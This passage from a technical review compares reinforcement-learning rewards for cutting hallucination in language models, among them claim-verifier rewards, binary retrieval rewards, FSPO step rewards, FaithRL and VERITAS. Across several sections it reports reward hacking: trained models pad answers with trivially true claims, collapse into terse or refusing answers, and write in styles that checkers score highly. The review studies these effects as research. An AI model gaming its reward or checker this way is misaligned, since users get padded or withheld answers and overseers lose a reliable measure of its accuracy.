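The competing method used the checker's verdicts to prepare examples for fine-tuning. VeriScore marked each step in a model's chain of thought as reliable or unreliable, GPT-5 rewrote the answer using only the reliable steps, and the model then trained on the marked reasoning and the new answer. This raised the three Qwen3 models by 2.6, 3.5 and 5.6 points, and Llama by 10.3. The answers became much shorter, so the improvement came largely from leaving things out. The Qwen3 models' answers shrank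 by 56% to 63%, which for the two smaller models includes the effect of a further training stage. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also tested VeriScore as a reward on reasoning models, as an alternative to its own all-or-nothing reward.

### Search while answering

Every result so far concerns what a model can state from memory. *Only Say What You Know* also tested models with retrieved text added to the prompt. This raised Qwen3-14B's score on biographies from 43.5 to 87.6, about ten times the gain from training with the claim-counting reward, which raised it to 47.7. On FAVA the gain from retrieved text was smaller, from 70.7 to 81.8, and for Qwen3-8B it was only 2 points.

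Chen and colleagues leave search to future work. They suggest that a model could identify the details it is unsure of, look them up, and use the results in its answer. Research on models that search for themselves has mostly used questions with short answers, which are easy to grade. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds rewards for thoroughness, factual grounding and connected evidence to the reward for a correct final answer. It argues that a model rewarded only for its final answer is not penalized for hallucinated steps.

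*O-Researcher* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to write long reports with the help of tools. Its reward weights report quality at 0.6, tool use at 0.2 and format at 0.2, so accuracy counts only as far as the quality score reflects it. The reports grew steadily longer during training. The paper treats this as a sign of more detail, but without a count of supported claims, it could equally be a sign of padding or more errors.

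Under the claim-counting reward, a model without search that is 50% sure of a date does best to leave it out of a good answer. With search, it could look up the date and include the right one, and the reward would reinforce checking. But search would also make padding easier, because any retrieved page supplies dozens of true sentences that VeriScore will accept, and a bonus of 0.1 for relevance would do little to prevent this.

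## An all-or-nothing reward for answers without errors

Under a reward that counts claims, a model can make up for a doubtful claim by adding safe ones. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, published in October 2025 by a team from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a reward that prevents this. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a checker finds no factual error anywhere in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The team tested it on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which already reason, so the results bear directly on whether a claim verifier can reduce hallucination in a reasoning model.

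### How the checker works

The training questions come from WildChat. Checking an answer takes three steps, the first of which happens before training.

1. A program searches Google with the reply that the question originally received from a chatbot, and saves up to ten web pages. The team dropped questions with fewer than three usable pages.
2. When the model answers the question during training, a keyword search picks the eight passages from those pages that best match the answer. Each passage has up to 512 tokens.
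3. Another model, Qwen3-32B, reads the question, the whole answer and the eight passages together and looks for contradictions, such as a wrong date or name. It returns 0 if it finds a clear one and 1 otherwise.

The checker doesn't split the answer into claims, so it handles two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time. But it has less evidence to work with. The binary reward uses eight passages for the whole answer, while the team's own version of VeriScore uses up to four passages of 256 tokens for each claim, or up to 120 passages for an answer with 30 claims. The saved pages also come from a search based on a different model's reply, so they may not cover details that only the model in training mentions.

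### Contradicted claims and unsupported claims

The team defines a correct answer as one whose information is all supported by evidence, but the reward uses a weaker test. The team instructs Qwen3-32B to give a score of 1 to an answer that contains information missing from the documents, as long as the answer doesn't contradict them.

| Claim | What the documents contain | VeriScore verdict | Effect on the binary reward |
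|---|---|---|---|
| True | Confirmation | Supported | None |
| True | Nothing on the point | Unsupported | None |
| False | A contradiction | Unsupported | Whole answer scores 0 |
| False | Nothing on the point | Unsupported | None |

The ten-claim answer about Marie Curie from the background section scores 7/11, or about 0.64, on the precision term of Chen and colleagues' reward. The answer gets a binary reward of 0 because it gives the wrong year of death. If the model corrects the year, the precision term rises to 0.73 and the binary reward to 1, even if the model invented the details about the photograph and the piano, which the search results didn't mention.

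A model could therefore learn to prefer false claims that are hard to look up over ones that are easy to refute. But the weaker test avoids VeriScore's rejections, which are its least reliable verdicts. The audit by Amatya and colleagues suggests that a reward based on support penalizes many claims that are fine.

The weaker test may also be the only practical one for long answers written from memory. If claims were independent and occurred at the rates that Song and colleagues' annotators found (55% supported, 2.8% contradicted), an answer with 40 claims would have no contradicted claim about 32% of the time and would almost never be fully supported. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a reward that is always 0. *SEVA* (2026) describes this failure in training models to check facts.

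### Why every claim is a risk

Suppose each claim in an answer has a chance $q$ of getting past the checker, independently of the others. An answer with $n$ claims then has an expected reward of

$$q^n$$

Under the binary reward, adding a claim multiplies the expected reward by that claim's own chance of passing, so no claim can raise the expected reward, and even one that is 99% likely to pass lowers it by 1%. Chen and colleagues' reward, by contrast, favours adding a claim that is likely enough to be supported. Under its instructions, the checker for the binary reward also doesn't count missing information as an error, so an answer of just "I don't know" earns the full reward.

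For example, a model asked about a minor chemist might have 8 solid claims, each with a 98% chance of passing, and 12 guesses, each with an 80% chance.

- If it states all 20, the expected reward is $0.98^8 \times 0.8^{12}$, or about 0.06.
- If it states only the 8 solid claims, the expected reward is about 0.85.
- If it says it doesn't know, the reward is 1.

Dropping the guesses gains 0.79, and dropping everything else gains only another 0.15. The reward therefore discourages weak claims the most, as its designers want, but it still favors dropping the other claims too. GRPO can strongly reinforce refusal on obscure subjects. If seven of eight answers contain an error and the eighth is a refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of about 2.65.

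Padding, by contrast, does not increase the binary reward. A biography with a single fact already gets a reward of 1 if that fact passes, and adding more facts can only lower it.

### What the KL penalty has to do

Only the KL penalty gives the model a reason to keep its detail. Training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the original model. If the optimisation were perfect, the result would be

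$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as $\beta$ shrinks, this approaches the original model restricted to the answers that score 1. Without any penalty, infinitely many policies are equally good, and one of them is to refuse every question.

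In the chemist example, suppose the original model gives the 20-claim answer 90% of the time, the 8-claim answer 9% of the time and a refusal 1% of the time. About 14% of its answers pass. Of those, 38% are 20-claim answers, 55% are 8-claim answers and 7% are refusals. A model that reproduced this mixture would earn a reward of 1 and still give a good deal of information about the chemist.

A model that always refused would also earn 1. It would do worse on the training objective only because it diverges more from the original model, 4.6 against 2.0. Leaving out GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the difference in the objective is about 0.008 with $\beta = 0.003$ and under 0.003 with $\beta = 0.001$. Training noise could easily hide such a small difference, so whether a model keeps its detail may depend a great deal on $\beta$ and on when training stops.

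### Results on Qwen3

The Washington team measured long-answer hallucination on biographies and on WildHallucinations, a set of questions about real people, places and products, many of them rare. GPT-4.1 extracted the claims, and a smaller version of it checked whether retrieved text supported each one. The test used a different checker from the training and a stricter standard, since it counted unsupported claims as errors, so it is less likely that the model had merely learned to pass Qwen3-32B's checks.

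They also ran AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4.1 compares the model's answers to general requests with a fixed reference model's answers, with an adjustment for length. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Hallucination rate, biographies | Hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual answers | 75.3% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 55.7% |
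| DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| Reward from a judge of overall quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9% |

The binary reward cut the hallucination rate by about 24 points, while the win rate barely changed and scores on maths and code held up. On Qwen3-4B, it lowered the average hallucination rate from 66.2% to 37.7%, while the VeriScore reward lowered it to 46.9%. Training with rewards from a judge of overall quality made hallucination worse, which is consistent with the suspicion that preference-based rewards contributed to R1's errors.

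On biographies, training cut Qwen3-8B's claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The trained model therefore made about 16 fewer wrong claims per answer. We would expect this from the chemist example if the KL penalty holds, because the model would drop guesses and keep solid facts. The result implies that the model could already identify doubtful claims well.

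The two fact-checking rewards produced similar accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, the binary reward's lead over VeriScore came almost entirely from biographies, and the two differed by 0.3 points on WildHallucinations. They differed much more in AlpacaEval win rate, which fell by 12.5 points with the VeriScore reward. The team found that the model trained with VeriScore wrote more general statements that were trivially true.

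That comparison is probably unfair to Chen and colleagues' full reward, because the Washington team describes its baseline as VeriScore alone, without the term for detail or the judge's term for relevance. Adding the judge raised the win rate by about 11 points in Chen and colleagues' tests, so a baseline with the judge would probably have lost less on AlpacaEval.

The stopping rule also makes the general scores hard to interpret. The team stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, including AlpacaEval. The small loss for the binary reward is therefore partly a result of selection, because the team would have stopped a run that lost much more. They stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps, compared with about 2,000 for the others, but the reported model had still lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score.

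### Other versions of the reward, and the collapse into short answers

The team tried three other rewards to find out which features of the binary reward matter.

- **VeriScore with a threshold.** An answer earns 1 if at least half its claims are supported, and 0 otherwise. The quality of the model's answers fell. Padding still works here, because enough safe claims can lift a poor answer over the threshold.
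- **The share of claims that aren't contradicted.** This uses the binary reward's weaker test but gives partial credit. The model learned to write correct statements that were less relevant, and its AlpacaEval score dropped.
- **A rating from 0 to 10.** Qwen3-32B rates the factual accuracy of the whole answer. The model learned to write in styles that the checker happened to rate highly.

The team concludes that the reward works because it judges the whole answer and gives no partial credit. The second variant is the strongest evidence for this, since it uses the same test for contradictions and still led to padding.

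The team's own test of the KL penalty contradicts its further claim that a binary reward "inherently resists reward hacking". With a coefficient of 0.001, the model learned to earn the reward with brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. With a coefficient of 0.003, its answers stayed detailed. The binary reward removes the incentive to pad answers but creates an incentive to say less, and in this test only the stronger KL penalty countered it.

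The description of this test doesn't name the model. The team's main training coefficients are 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B. The test was much more likely run on Qwen3-4B, since 0.003 was the value that worked and became that model's main setting. If it was run on Qwen3-8B, the headline model was trained with 0.001, the setting that caused the collapse, yet its AlpacaEval score hardly changed. The paper could also have listed the two settings the wrong way round. If the test did use Qwen3-4B, a coefficient that works for one model ruins another of the same family and half the size, so anyone who uses this reward has to find the right value by trial.

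### A re-run with almost no effect on Qwen3

*Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) reports results for five models trained with the binary reward as a baseline for the paper's own method. The table gives their VeriScore precision, recall and combined score ($F_1$) before and after training.

| Model | Combined score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 → 59.7 | 55.1 → 54.9 | 75.0 → 73.2 |
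| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 → 65.8 | 60.2 → 62.7 | 79.4 → 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 → 68.5 | 62.7 → 63.8 | 79.9 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 → 60.1 | 56.4 → 54.6 | 63.2 → 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 → 68.1 | 62.9 → 62.6 | 67.7 → 81.0 |

Both teams trained Qwen3-8B, but its precision rose by 2.5 points in the later study, compared with 24 points in the Washington team's original study. On biographies alone, precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6% in the later study but rose from 23.8% to 54.2% in the original.

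The choice of measure can't explain this gap. Precision is one minus the hallucination rate, so the two teams' figures measure the same thing. The combined score would also have shown the original effect. With the 26 expected claims that Song and colleagues use for biographies, going from 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6 raises the combined score from about 31 to 43. The teams checked claims against different evidence, which affects the level of the scores. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, precision on biographies dropped by about 20 points. But each team used the same evidence before and after training, so the choice of evidence could produce a gap this large only if it specifically favoured the trained model.

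The training questions are a weak explanation. The re-run's researchers took theirs from ELI5, a collection of Reddit threads in which people ask for simple explanations, though they mention it only as the source of questions for their own method. Answers to such questions contain fewer names and dates, so a checker that looks for contradictions would find fewer. But Chen and colleagues also trained on general questions, and their model improved greatly on biographies.

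A strong KL penalty would fit the Qwen3 results better. The re-run's appendix includes the penalty in its formula but doesn't give the coefficient's value. If too small a coefficient makes a model collapse into short answers, too large a one would keep the model close to where it started, and the three Qwen3 models did stay close. Too little training would have the same effect. The Washington team's runs covered about 2,000 steps with 128 answers per step, or roughly 256,000 answers. The re-run's appendix doesn't give the number of steps for the baselines, the learning rate or the verifier's name, and the researchers had not released their code.

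The re-run's VeriScore baseline also failed, leaving Qwen3-8B's precision at 60.3%, although the Washington team had cut hallucination by 21 points with a VeriScore reward on the same model. The sparse-reward problem that *SEVA* describes can't be the cause there, because VeriScore gives partial credit. Since both rewards failed in the same way, the most likely cause is something the two runs shared, such as the coefficient, the amount of training or the questions. The re-run is therefore poor evidence against the binary reward in particular, but it does suggest that the original result depends on settings that another team may not reproduce.

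The gains on the Llama models are harder to explain and shouldn't count as evidence for the binary reward. Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose by 13 points while its precision stayed flat, so it must have made more claims, both correct and incorrect, which the binary reward doesn't encourage. The VeriScore baseline produced nearly identical figures (63.0% precision and 80.6% recall), although its incentives are quite different. If the "before" figures describe the Llama models without the fine-tuning that taught them to reason, that fine-tuning could account for most of the change.

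### A stricter test on two more models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested an all-or-nothing reward that also fails an answer for unsupported sentences. They trained Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B with GRPO, using eight answers per question. Half of their 4,000 training questions came with a document to answer from.

The researchers had language models write a checklist of the points a good answer to each question should cover, and scored the answers against it. They also had GPT-4.1 compare the models' creative writing with that of a fixed model, to see whether the training harmed an unrelated skill. The "combined" reward in the table gives a weight of 0.5 to the all-or-nothing verdict, 0.4 to the checklist score and 0.1 to a judge's preference.

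| Model | Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist score | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | All-or-nothing | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | Combined | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 29% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 21% | 0.36 | 19.4 | 5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | All-or-nothing | 51% | 0.16 | 8.6 | 2% |
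| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Combined | 38% | 0.46 | 17.8 | 6% |

The all-or-nothing reward doubled the share of clean answers but made both models leave out much of what the question called for. In early runs, before Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers became much shorter within a few steps. The Washington team found the same collapse with a weak KL penalty. Wang and colleagues' stricter test probably made the collapse worse, since an answer also loses the whole reward for a true sentence with no evidence behind it. They list no KL coefficient among their training settings. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removed the KL penalty and subtracted points for answers with little relevant information.

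The results also varied widely by task, which the averages don't show. When Qwen3-4B had a document to work from, training raised its share of error-free answers on one test from about 44% to 81%. On LongFact, where it answered from memory, the share rose from about 17% to 33%, while the number of factual sentences fell only from 23 to 20. On biographies from memory, fewer than 1% of the trained model's answers were error-free. Wang and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the model lacked and their training didn't supply. An all-or-nothing reward should also have little to reinforce on a subject where most claims are guesses, because almost every answer will contain an error.

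The combined reward did better than no training on every measure except the length of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers. It rewards detail directly, whereas the binary reward relies on the KL penalty to preserve it. Suppose a checklist has ten required points and the answer has a 40% chance of being free of errors. Covering one more point adds 0.032 to the reward, and a mistake in it would lower the expected reward by at most half of that 40%, or 0.2. The point is then worth including if the model is at least about 85% sure of it, whereas under the purely binary reward no confidence short of certainty would be enough.

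The combined reward produced fewer error-free answers than the all-or-nothing one on both models. It also needs a separate checklist for every training question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote these checklists, and the test scores came from similar ones, so part of the gain in coverage may come from practice on the same kind of checklist.

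## Rewarding the truth of individual reasoning steps

The claim-counting reward and the all-or-nothing reward both score only the final answer, so GRPO can still reinforce false sentences in the chain of thought. A step-level reward addresses this by giving each sentence there its own advantage.

In their 2025 NeurIPS paper *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng introduced Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), an early method for rewarding the truth of individual reasoning steps.

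### How FSPO adjusts the advantage

FSPO needs questions that come with a known answer and with passages containing the relevant facts. For each output that the model writes, a program splits the chain of thought into sentences, and a claim verifier compares each sentence with the passages. A sentence scores

- 1 if the passages entail it, meaning that it has to be true if they are;
- −1 if the passages contradict it;
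- 0 if they do neither, which covers phrases such as "Wait" as well as claims that the passages don't mention.

The reward for the whole output is the verifiable-answer reward (1 or 0) plus the average of the $N$ sentence scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

GRPO turns $R$ into an advantage $A$ for the whole output. FSPO then sets an advantage for each sentence. Li and Ng state the rule case by case, but it reduces to this:

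$$\hat{A}_j = \begin{cases} |A| & \text{if } s_j = 1 \\ -|A| & \text{if } s_j = -1 \\ A & \text{if } s_j = 0 \end{cases}$$

A supported sentence always becomes more likely and a contradicted one always becomes less likely. A neutral sentence becomes more or less likely along with the whole output.

Suppose the question is "In which country was the husband of the first woman to win a Nobel Prize born?" One output answers "Poland" and has an advantage of −0.8. Another correctly answers "France" and has an advantage of +0.8.

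| Final answer | Sentence in the chain of thought | Score | Advantage under plain GRPO | Advantage under FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. | 1 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Poland | Her husband Pierre was born in Warsaw. | −1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Poland | The couple met at a concert. | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| France | Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. | 1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
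| France | She married Pierre Curie in 1896. | −1 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| France | The couple met at a concert. | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| France | Pierre was born in Paris. | 1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The rule preserves a true sentence from a failed attempt, which plain GRPO would discourage, and penalizes the wrong wedding date in a successful one. It also penalizes a false sentence that the model corrects in the next line, whereas Chen and colleagues' reward does not.

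### Side effects of scoring each sentence

FSPO doesn't check whether a true sentence helps to answer the question. The sentence scores of the "France" output average 0.25. If the model added four irrelevant facts that the passages support, the average would rise to 0.625. This would increase the reward by 0.375, more than a third of the reward for a correct final answer. Each irrelevant fact would also get a positive advantage.

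The size of the advantage creates another oddity because it is largest for the outputs furthest from the group's average, including the worst ones. If three of four outputs are right and all have the same average sentence score, the wrong output has an advantage of −1.73 and each right one has 0.58. A true sentence in the wrong output then gets +1.73, three times what it would get in a right output, though it may have led the model to its wrong answer.

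The model invented the concert, but the sentence gets no factual penalty because the passages don't say how the couple met. In the right output, training reinforces it as strongly as a true sentence. It does lower the average, since a supported sentence would have scored 1. But if the model replaced the wrong wedding date with another invention that the passages don't cover, the average would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The binary reward also doesn't penalize inventions that the passages don't cover.

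Li and Ng argue that sentence scores can free a model that is stuck on a wrong answer, one of the problems in their theorems, because any supported or contradicted sentence produces an update. This is true only if the outputs in a group receive different rewards. When a model writes the same chain of thought every time, $A$ is 0 and so is every adjusted advantage.

### Training data and results

Li and Ng trained three models on one pass through a mix of 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 maths problems. The factual questions come from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose multi-hop questions require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Li and Ng used ordinary GRPO for the maths problems, so the sentence scores affected only about a fifth of the training data. The published prompts contain only the question, which suggests that the model reasoned from memory and only the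 verifier read the Wikipedia passages.

The verifier was HHEM-2.1, a classifier from Vectara, the company that runs the summary test. Li and Ng don't explain how they turn its output into three verdicts, so it's unclear how well the verifier distinguishes sentences that the passages contradict from sentences that they don't address.

The table gives the percentage of correct or truthful answers before and after training. GSM8K contains school maths problems and MATH-500 contains competition problems.

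| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 65.2 → 89.5 | 35.7 → 75.5 | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.2 → 89.4 | 51.6 → 74.7 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.5 → 86.2 | 33.1 → 68.3 | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

All three models improved on every test, but these figures combine the effects of the maths training, the sentence scores and practice with the answer format. On HaluEval-QA, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 83.0%, compared with 70.2% for OpenAI's o1. This result needs particular caution because the test questions come from HotpotQA, which also supplied some of the training questions.

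None of the tests scores a long answer claim by claim. The factual training questions have answers of a few words, and the sentence scores apply only to the chain of thought. A model might well write more accurate biographies after learning to reason from true statements, but Li and Ng didn't test this.

Li and Ng also varied the number of factual questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 was similar with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions but fell with 8,000, which they attribute to the factual data crowding out maths ability. HaluEval-QA accuracy rose as the number increased to 2,000, and larger sets gave mediocre results. The main runs use 2,000, the best amount for HaluEval-QA, so the reported score on that test may be somewhat inflated.

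### Comparisons with plain GRPO

To isolate the method's effect, Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base in three ways on the same data: with the answer reward alone, with the sentence scores added to the reward, and with the full method, including the changes of sign. The full method did best throughout training on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. Its outputs were about as long as those from plain GRPO, and their sentences had a higher average factual score. This higher score is weaker evidence if it came from HHEM-2.1, because training would then mainly have raised the same score it rewarded.

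Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, re-ran FSPO and plain GRPO with identical settings on three other models. They used a mix close to Li and Ng's, with 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 maths problems. The table shows the score with plain GRPO, then with FSPO.

| Model | MATH-500 | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 73.4 → 72.0 | 51.1 → 54.3 | 19.6 → 18.7 | 9.7 → 10.9 |
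| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 84.8 → 83.6 | 69.8 → 73.4 | 54.5 → 49.1 | 17.8 → 18.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.0 → 52.8 | 69.8 → 68.9 | 40.3 → 41.1 | 23.8 → 25.2 |

FSPO gained about a point on HotpotQA, which supplied the factual training questions, and lost about a point on MATH-500. The results on the other two tests were mixed. Qwen3-4B-Base started at 48.0% on HaluEval-QA, the same starting score as Qwen2.5-7B-Base, but reached only 54.3% with FSPO. The original result of 83.0% therefore doesn't seem to hold for the method in general. But Hu and colleagues were testing their own rival method, so they had less reason to tune FSPO, and all their models differ from Li and Ng's.

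The large gains in Li and Ng's table probably come from GRPO itself. In the maths results, plain GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 54.4% to 73.4% on MATH-500.

### Penalties for repetition and a second attempt

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a passage in the prompt. The models learned to earn the step reward with sentences that were correct but added no information. The paper's method, FaithRL, differs from FSPO in three ways.

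If the final answer is wrong, the reward is −1 for every token of the chain of thought, even in true sentences. If the answer is right, each sentence gets 1 if HHEM-2.1 classifies it as consistent with the passage and −1 if not, with no neutral verdict that would let invented claims go unpenalized.

FaithRL also subtracts points for repetition. An embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, compares each sentence with the earlier ones. If a true sentence is too similar to an earlier one, it loses 0.2, and the next sentence that returns to the same point loses 0.4. The fifth return earns nothing. This penalty doesn't address irrelevance, since a new fact from an unrelated part of the passage would still earn 1. FaithRL separately penalizes repeated strings of words.

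The last change affects how the model generates its outputs. When the verifier finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the chain of thought just before that sentence and has the model continue from there. The original and the new version are identical up to the cut, so any difference in reward is assigned to the text after it.

Nie and colleagues also trained models with plain GRPO and FSPO and averaged the results over five runs. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of answers that a language-model judge found faithful to the passage, and the second is accuracy, measured by word overlap with the known answer.

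| Model | Untrained | Plain GRPO | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 69.5 / 54.2 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

FSPO barely changed the results of the two Qwen3 models. It still did better than plain GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, because GRPO made that model's answers noticeably less faithful. FaithRL did best on both measures for all three models.

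FaithRL's lead seems to come mainly from the second attempts, not the sentence scores. Without the second attempts, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell to 67.2% faithful answers and 54.3% accuracy. That is close to FSPO's result, and the faithfulness is well below plain GRPO's 77.3%. Removing the penalty for returning to the same point lowered faithfulness by only about 2 points and accuracy by about 1. Comparing two continuations of the same reasoning may give a clearer signal than scoring each sentence. All the questions have short answers and the prompt includes the supporting text, so the experiment doesn't test recall.

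### One quality score for the whole chain of thought

A cheaper option is to give the chain of thought a single score. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tried this as a side experiment on a method whose basic reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. They tested three ways of combining that outcome reward, $r$, with a score $q$ for the quality of the reasoning:

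- Multiplicative: $r \times (1 + q)$.
- Additive: $r + \lambda q$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight.
- Conditional: $r \times q$ if the answer is correct, and $r$ alone if it isn't.

If $q$ runs from 0 for poor reasoning to 1 for good reasoning, the formulas give these rewards:

| Final answer | Reasoning | Multiplicative | Additive | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Good | 2 | 1 + λ | 1 |
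| Correct | Poor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Abstains | Good | 0 | λ | 0 |
| Abstains | Poor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Good | −2 | −1 + λ | −1 |
| Wrong | Poor | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The multiplicative formula gives a wrong answer a lower reward when the reasoning is better, which is not what a designer would want. Under the conditional formula, a correct answer with poor reasoning earns no more than "I don't know". Only the additive formula gives better reasoning a higher reward whatever the outcome.

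Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each version on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with retrieved documents. Truthfulness here is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Reward | Truthfulness | Wrong answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 5.3 | 43.5% | 50.2 |
| Outcome only | 37.2 | 19.4% | 56.6 |
| Multiplicative | 37.0 | 19.4% | 54.7 |
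| Additive | 36.1 | 19.1% | 59.1 |
| Conditional | 35.6 | 19.3% | 55.1 |

The outcome reward alone raised the reasoning score by 6.4 points. Of the three combinations, only the additive one raised it further, by 2.5 points, but truthfulness fell by 1.1 points. The other two were meant to improve the reasoning score but lowered it. These differences are small enough that some could be due to chance.

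The reasoning score adds little here to what the answer reward already teaches, because it largely repeats the outcome. In the untrained model, the average reasoning score was 92% for correct answers, 12.1% for wrong answers and 0% for abstentions. Scoring each sentence gives more information in principle, since it can reveal a false sentence in a chain of thought that reaches a correct answer.

### Rewarding the use of search results

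A model that searches while it reasons produces its own evidence, so a verifier doesn't need passages prepared in advance. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, used this to train a search model with a method called VERITAS, which rewards the links between stages of the work. They define three kinds of faithfulness:

- Think–search: the search query follows from the need that the model has just described.
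- Information–think: the reasoning after a search uses the results and doesn't contradict them.
- Think–answer: the last stretch of reasoning supports the final answer.

On the question about Marie Curie's husband, a faithful model would note that it needs Pierre's birthplace, search for it, write down that the page lists Paris, and answer "France".

Xu and colleagues first tested existing search models that had been rewarded only for correct answers. One of them, Search-R1, scored 93.5% on think–search faithfulness for questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, but only 68.5% on information–think faithfulness. A version whose developers had added a reward for correct formatting was slightly more accurate but scored only 24.1% on information–think faithfulness. After a search, it often wrote that it needed to find something out and then issued the next query without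 discussing the documents. The formatting reward had apparently removed the content of the reasoning without making the answers less accurate.

The VERITAS reward adds small bonuses to the ordinary reward for an exact match with the known answer:

$$R = R_{\text{match}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{info-think}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{think-answer}}$$

Think–search faithfulness has a weight of zero because the models already did well on it. For the think–answer bonus, a program checks whether the answer appears in the last stretch of reasoning. The information–think bonus needs a judge, so Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to reproduce its labels on 24,000 of them. The smaller model agreed with one researcher's labels on 91 of 100 examples.

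The policy model was Qwen2.5-7B-Base, trained with PPO as Search-R1 was. The table gives averages over seven question-answering tests.

| Training | Exact match | Information–think | Think–answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (answer reward only) | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| With the information–think bonus | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| With both bonuses | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

The improvement came from the information–think bonus, since adding the other bonus changed almost nothing. The gain in accuracy is small but seems real, as three further runs with the information–think bonus gave 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%. The gain in information–think faithfulness is less certain, because Xu and colleagues used the same small judge to train the model and to measure the result.

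In the runs reported above, the model trained on correct answers alone for one epoch (one pass through the data), and the bonuses then grew to full strength over the next half epoch. When the information–think bonus applied from the start, faithfulness rose to 76.6%, but accuracy reached only 43.3%. Xu and colleagues regard this as reward hacking, in which the model settles early on reasoning that the judge scores highly and explores fewer ways to find the answer. Bonus weights above 0.05 also lowered performance.

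VERITAS rewards agreement with the retrieved pages, even when they are wrong. If a search returns a page with the wrong birthplace, a model that repeats the error still earns the bonus. Only the exact-match reward penalizes the result, and it exists only for questions with a known short answer.

### Step rewards without supplied evidence

Hu and colleagues' own method, SSC-GRPO, uses no documents. They argue that many false statements in a chain of thought concern things the model knows. To test this, they had Qwen3-4B-Instruct answer 2,500 questions and used a much larger model to locate the error in each wrong solution. When the error was a false fact, the larger model asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct about that fact in a separate question. About 23% of all solutions failed on a fact that Qwen3-4B-Instruct got right when asked separately, while about 4% failed on one it got wrong both times. This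 resembles the mismatch that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found between short and long answers.

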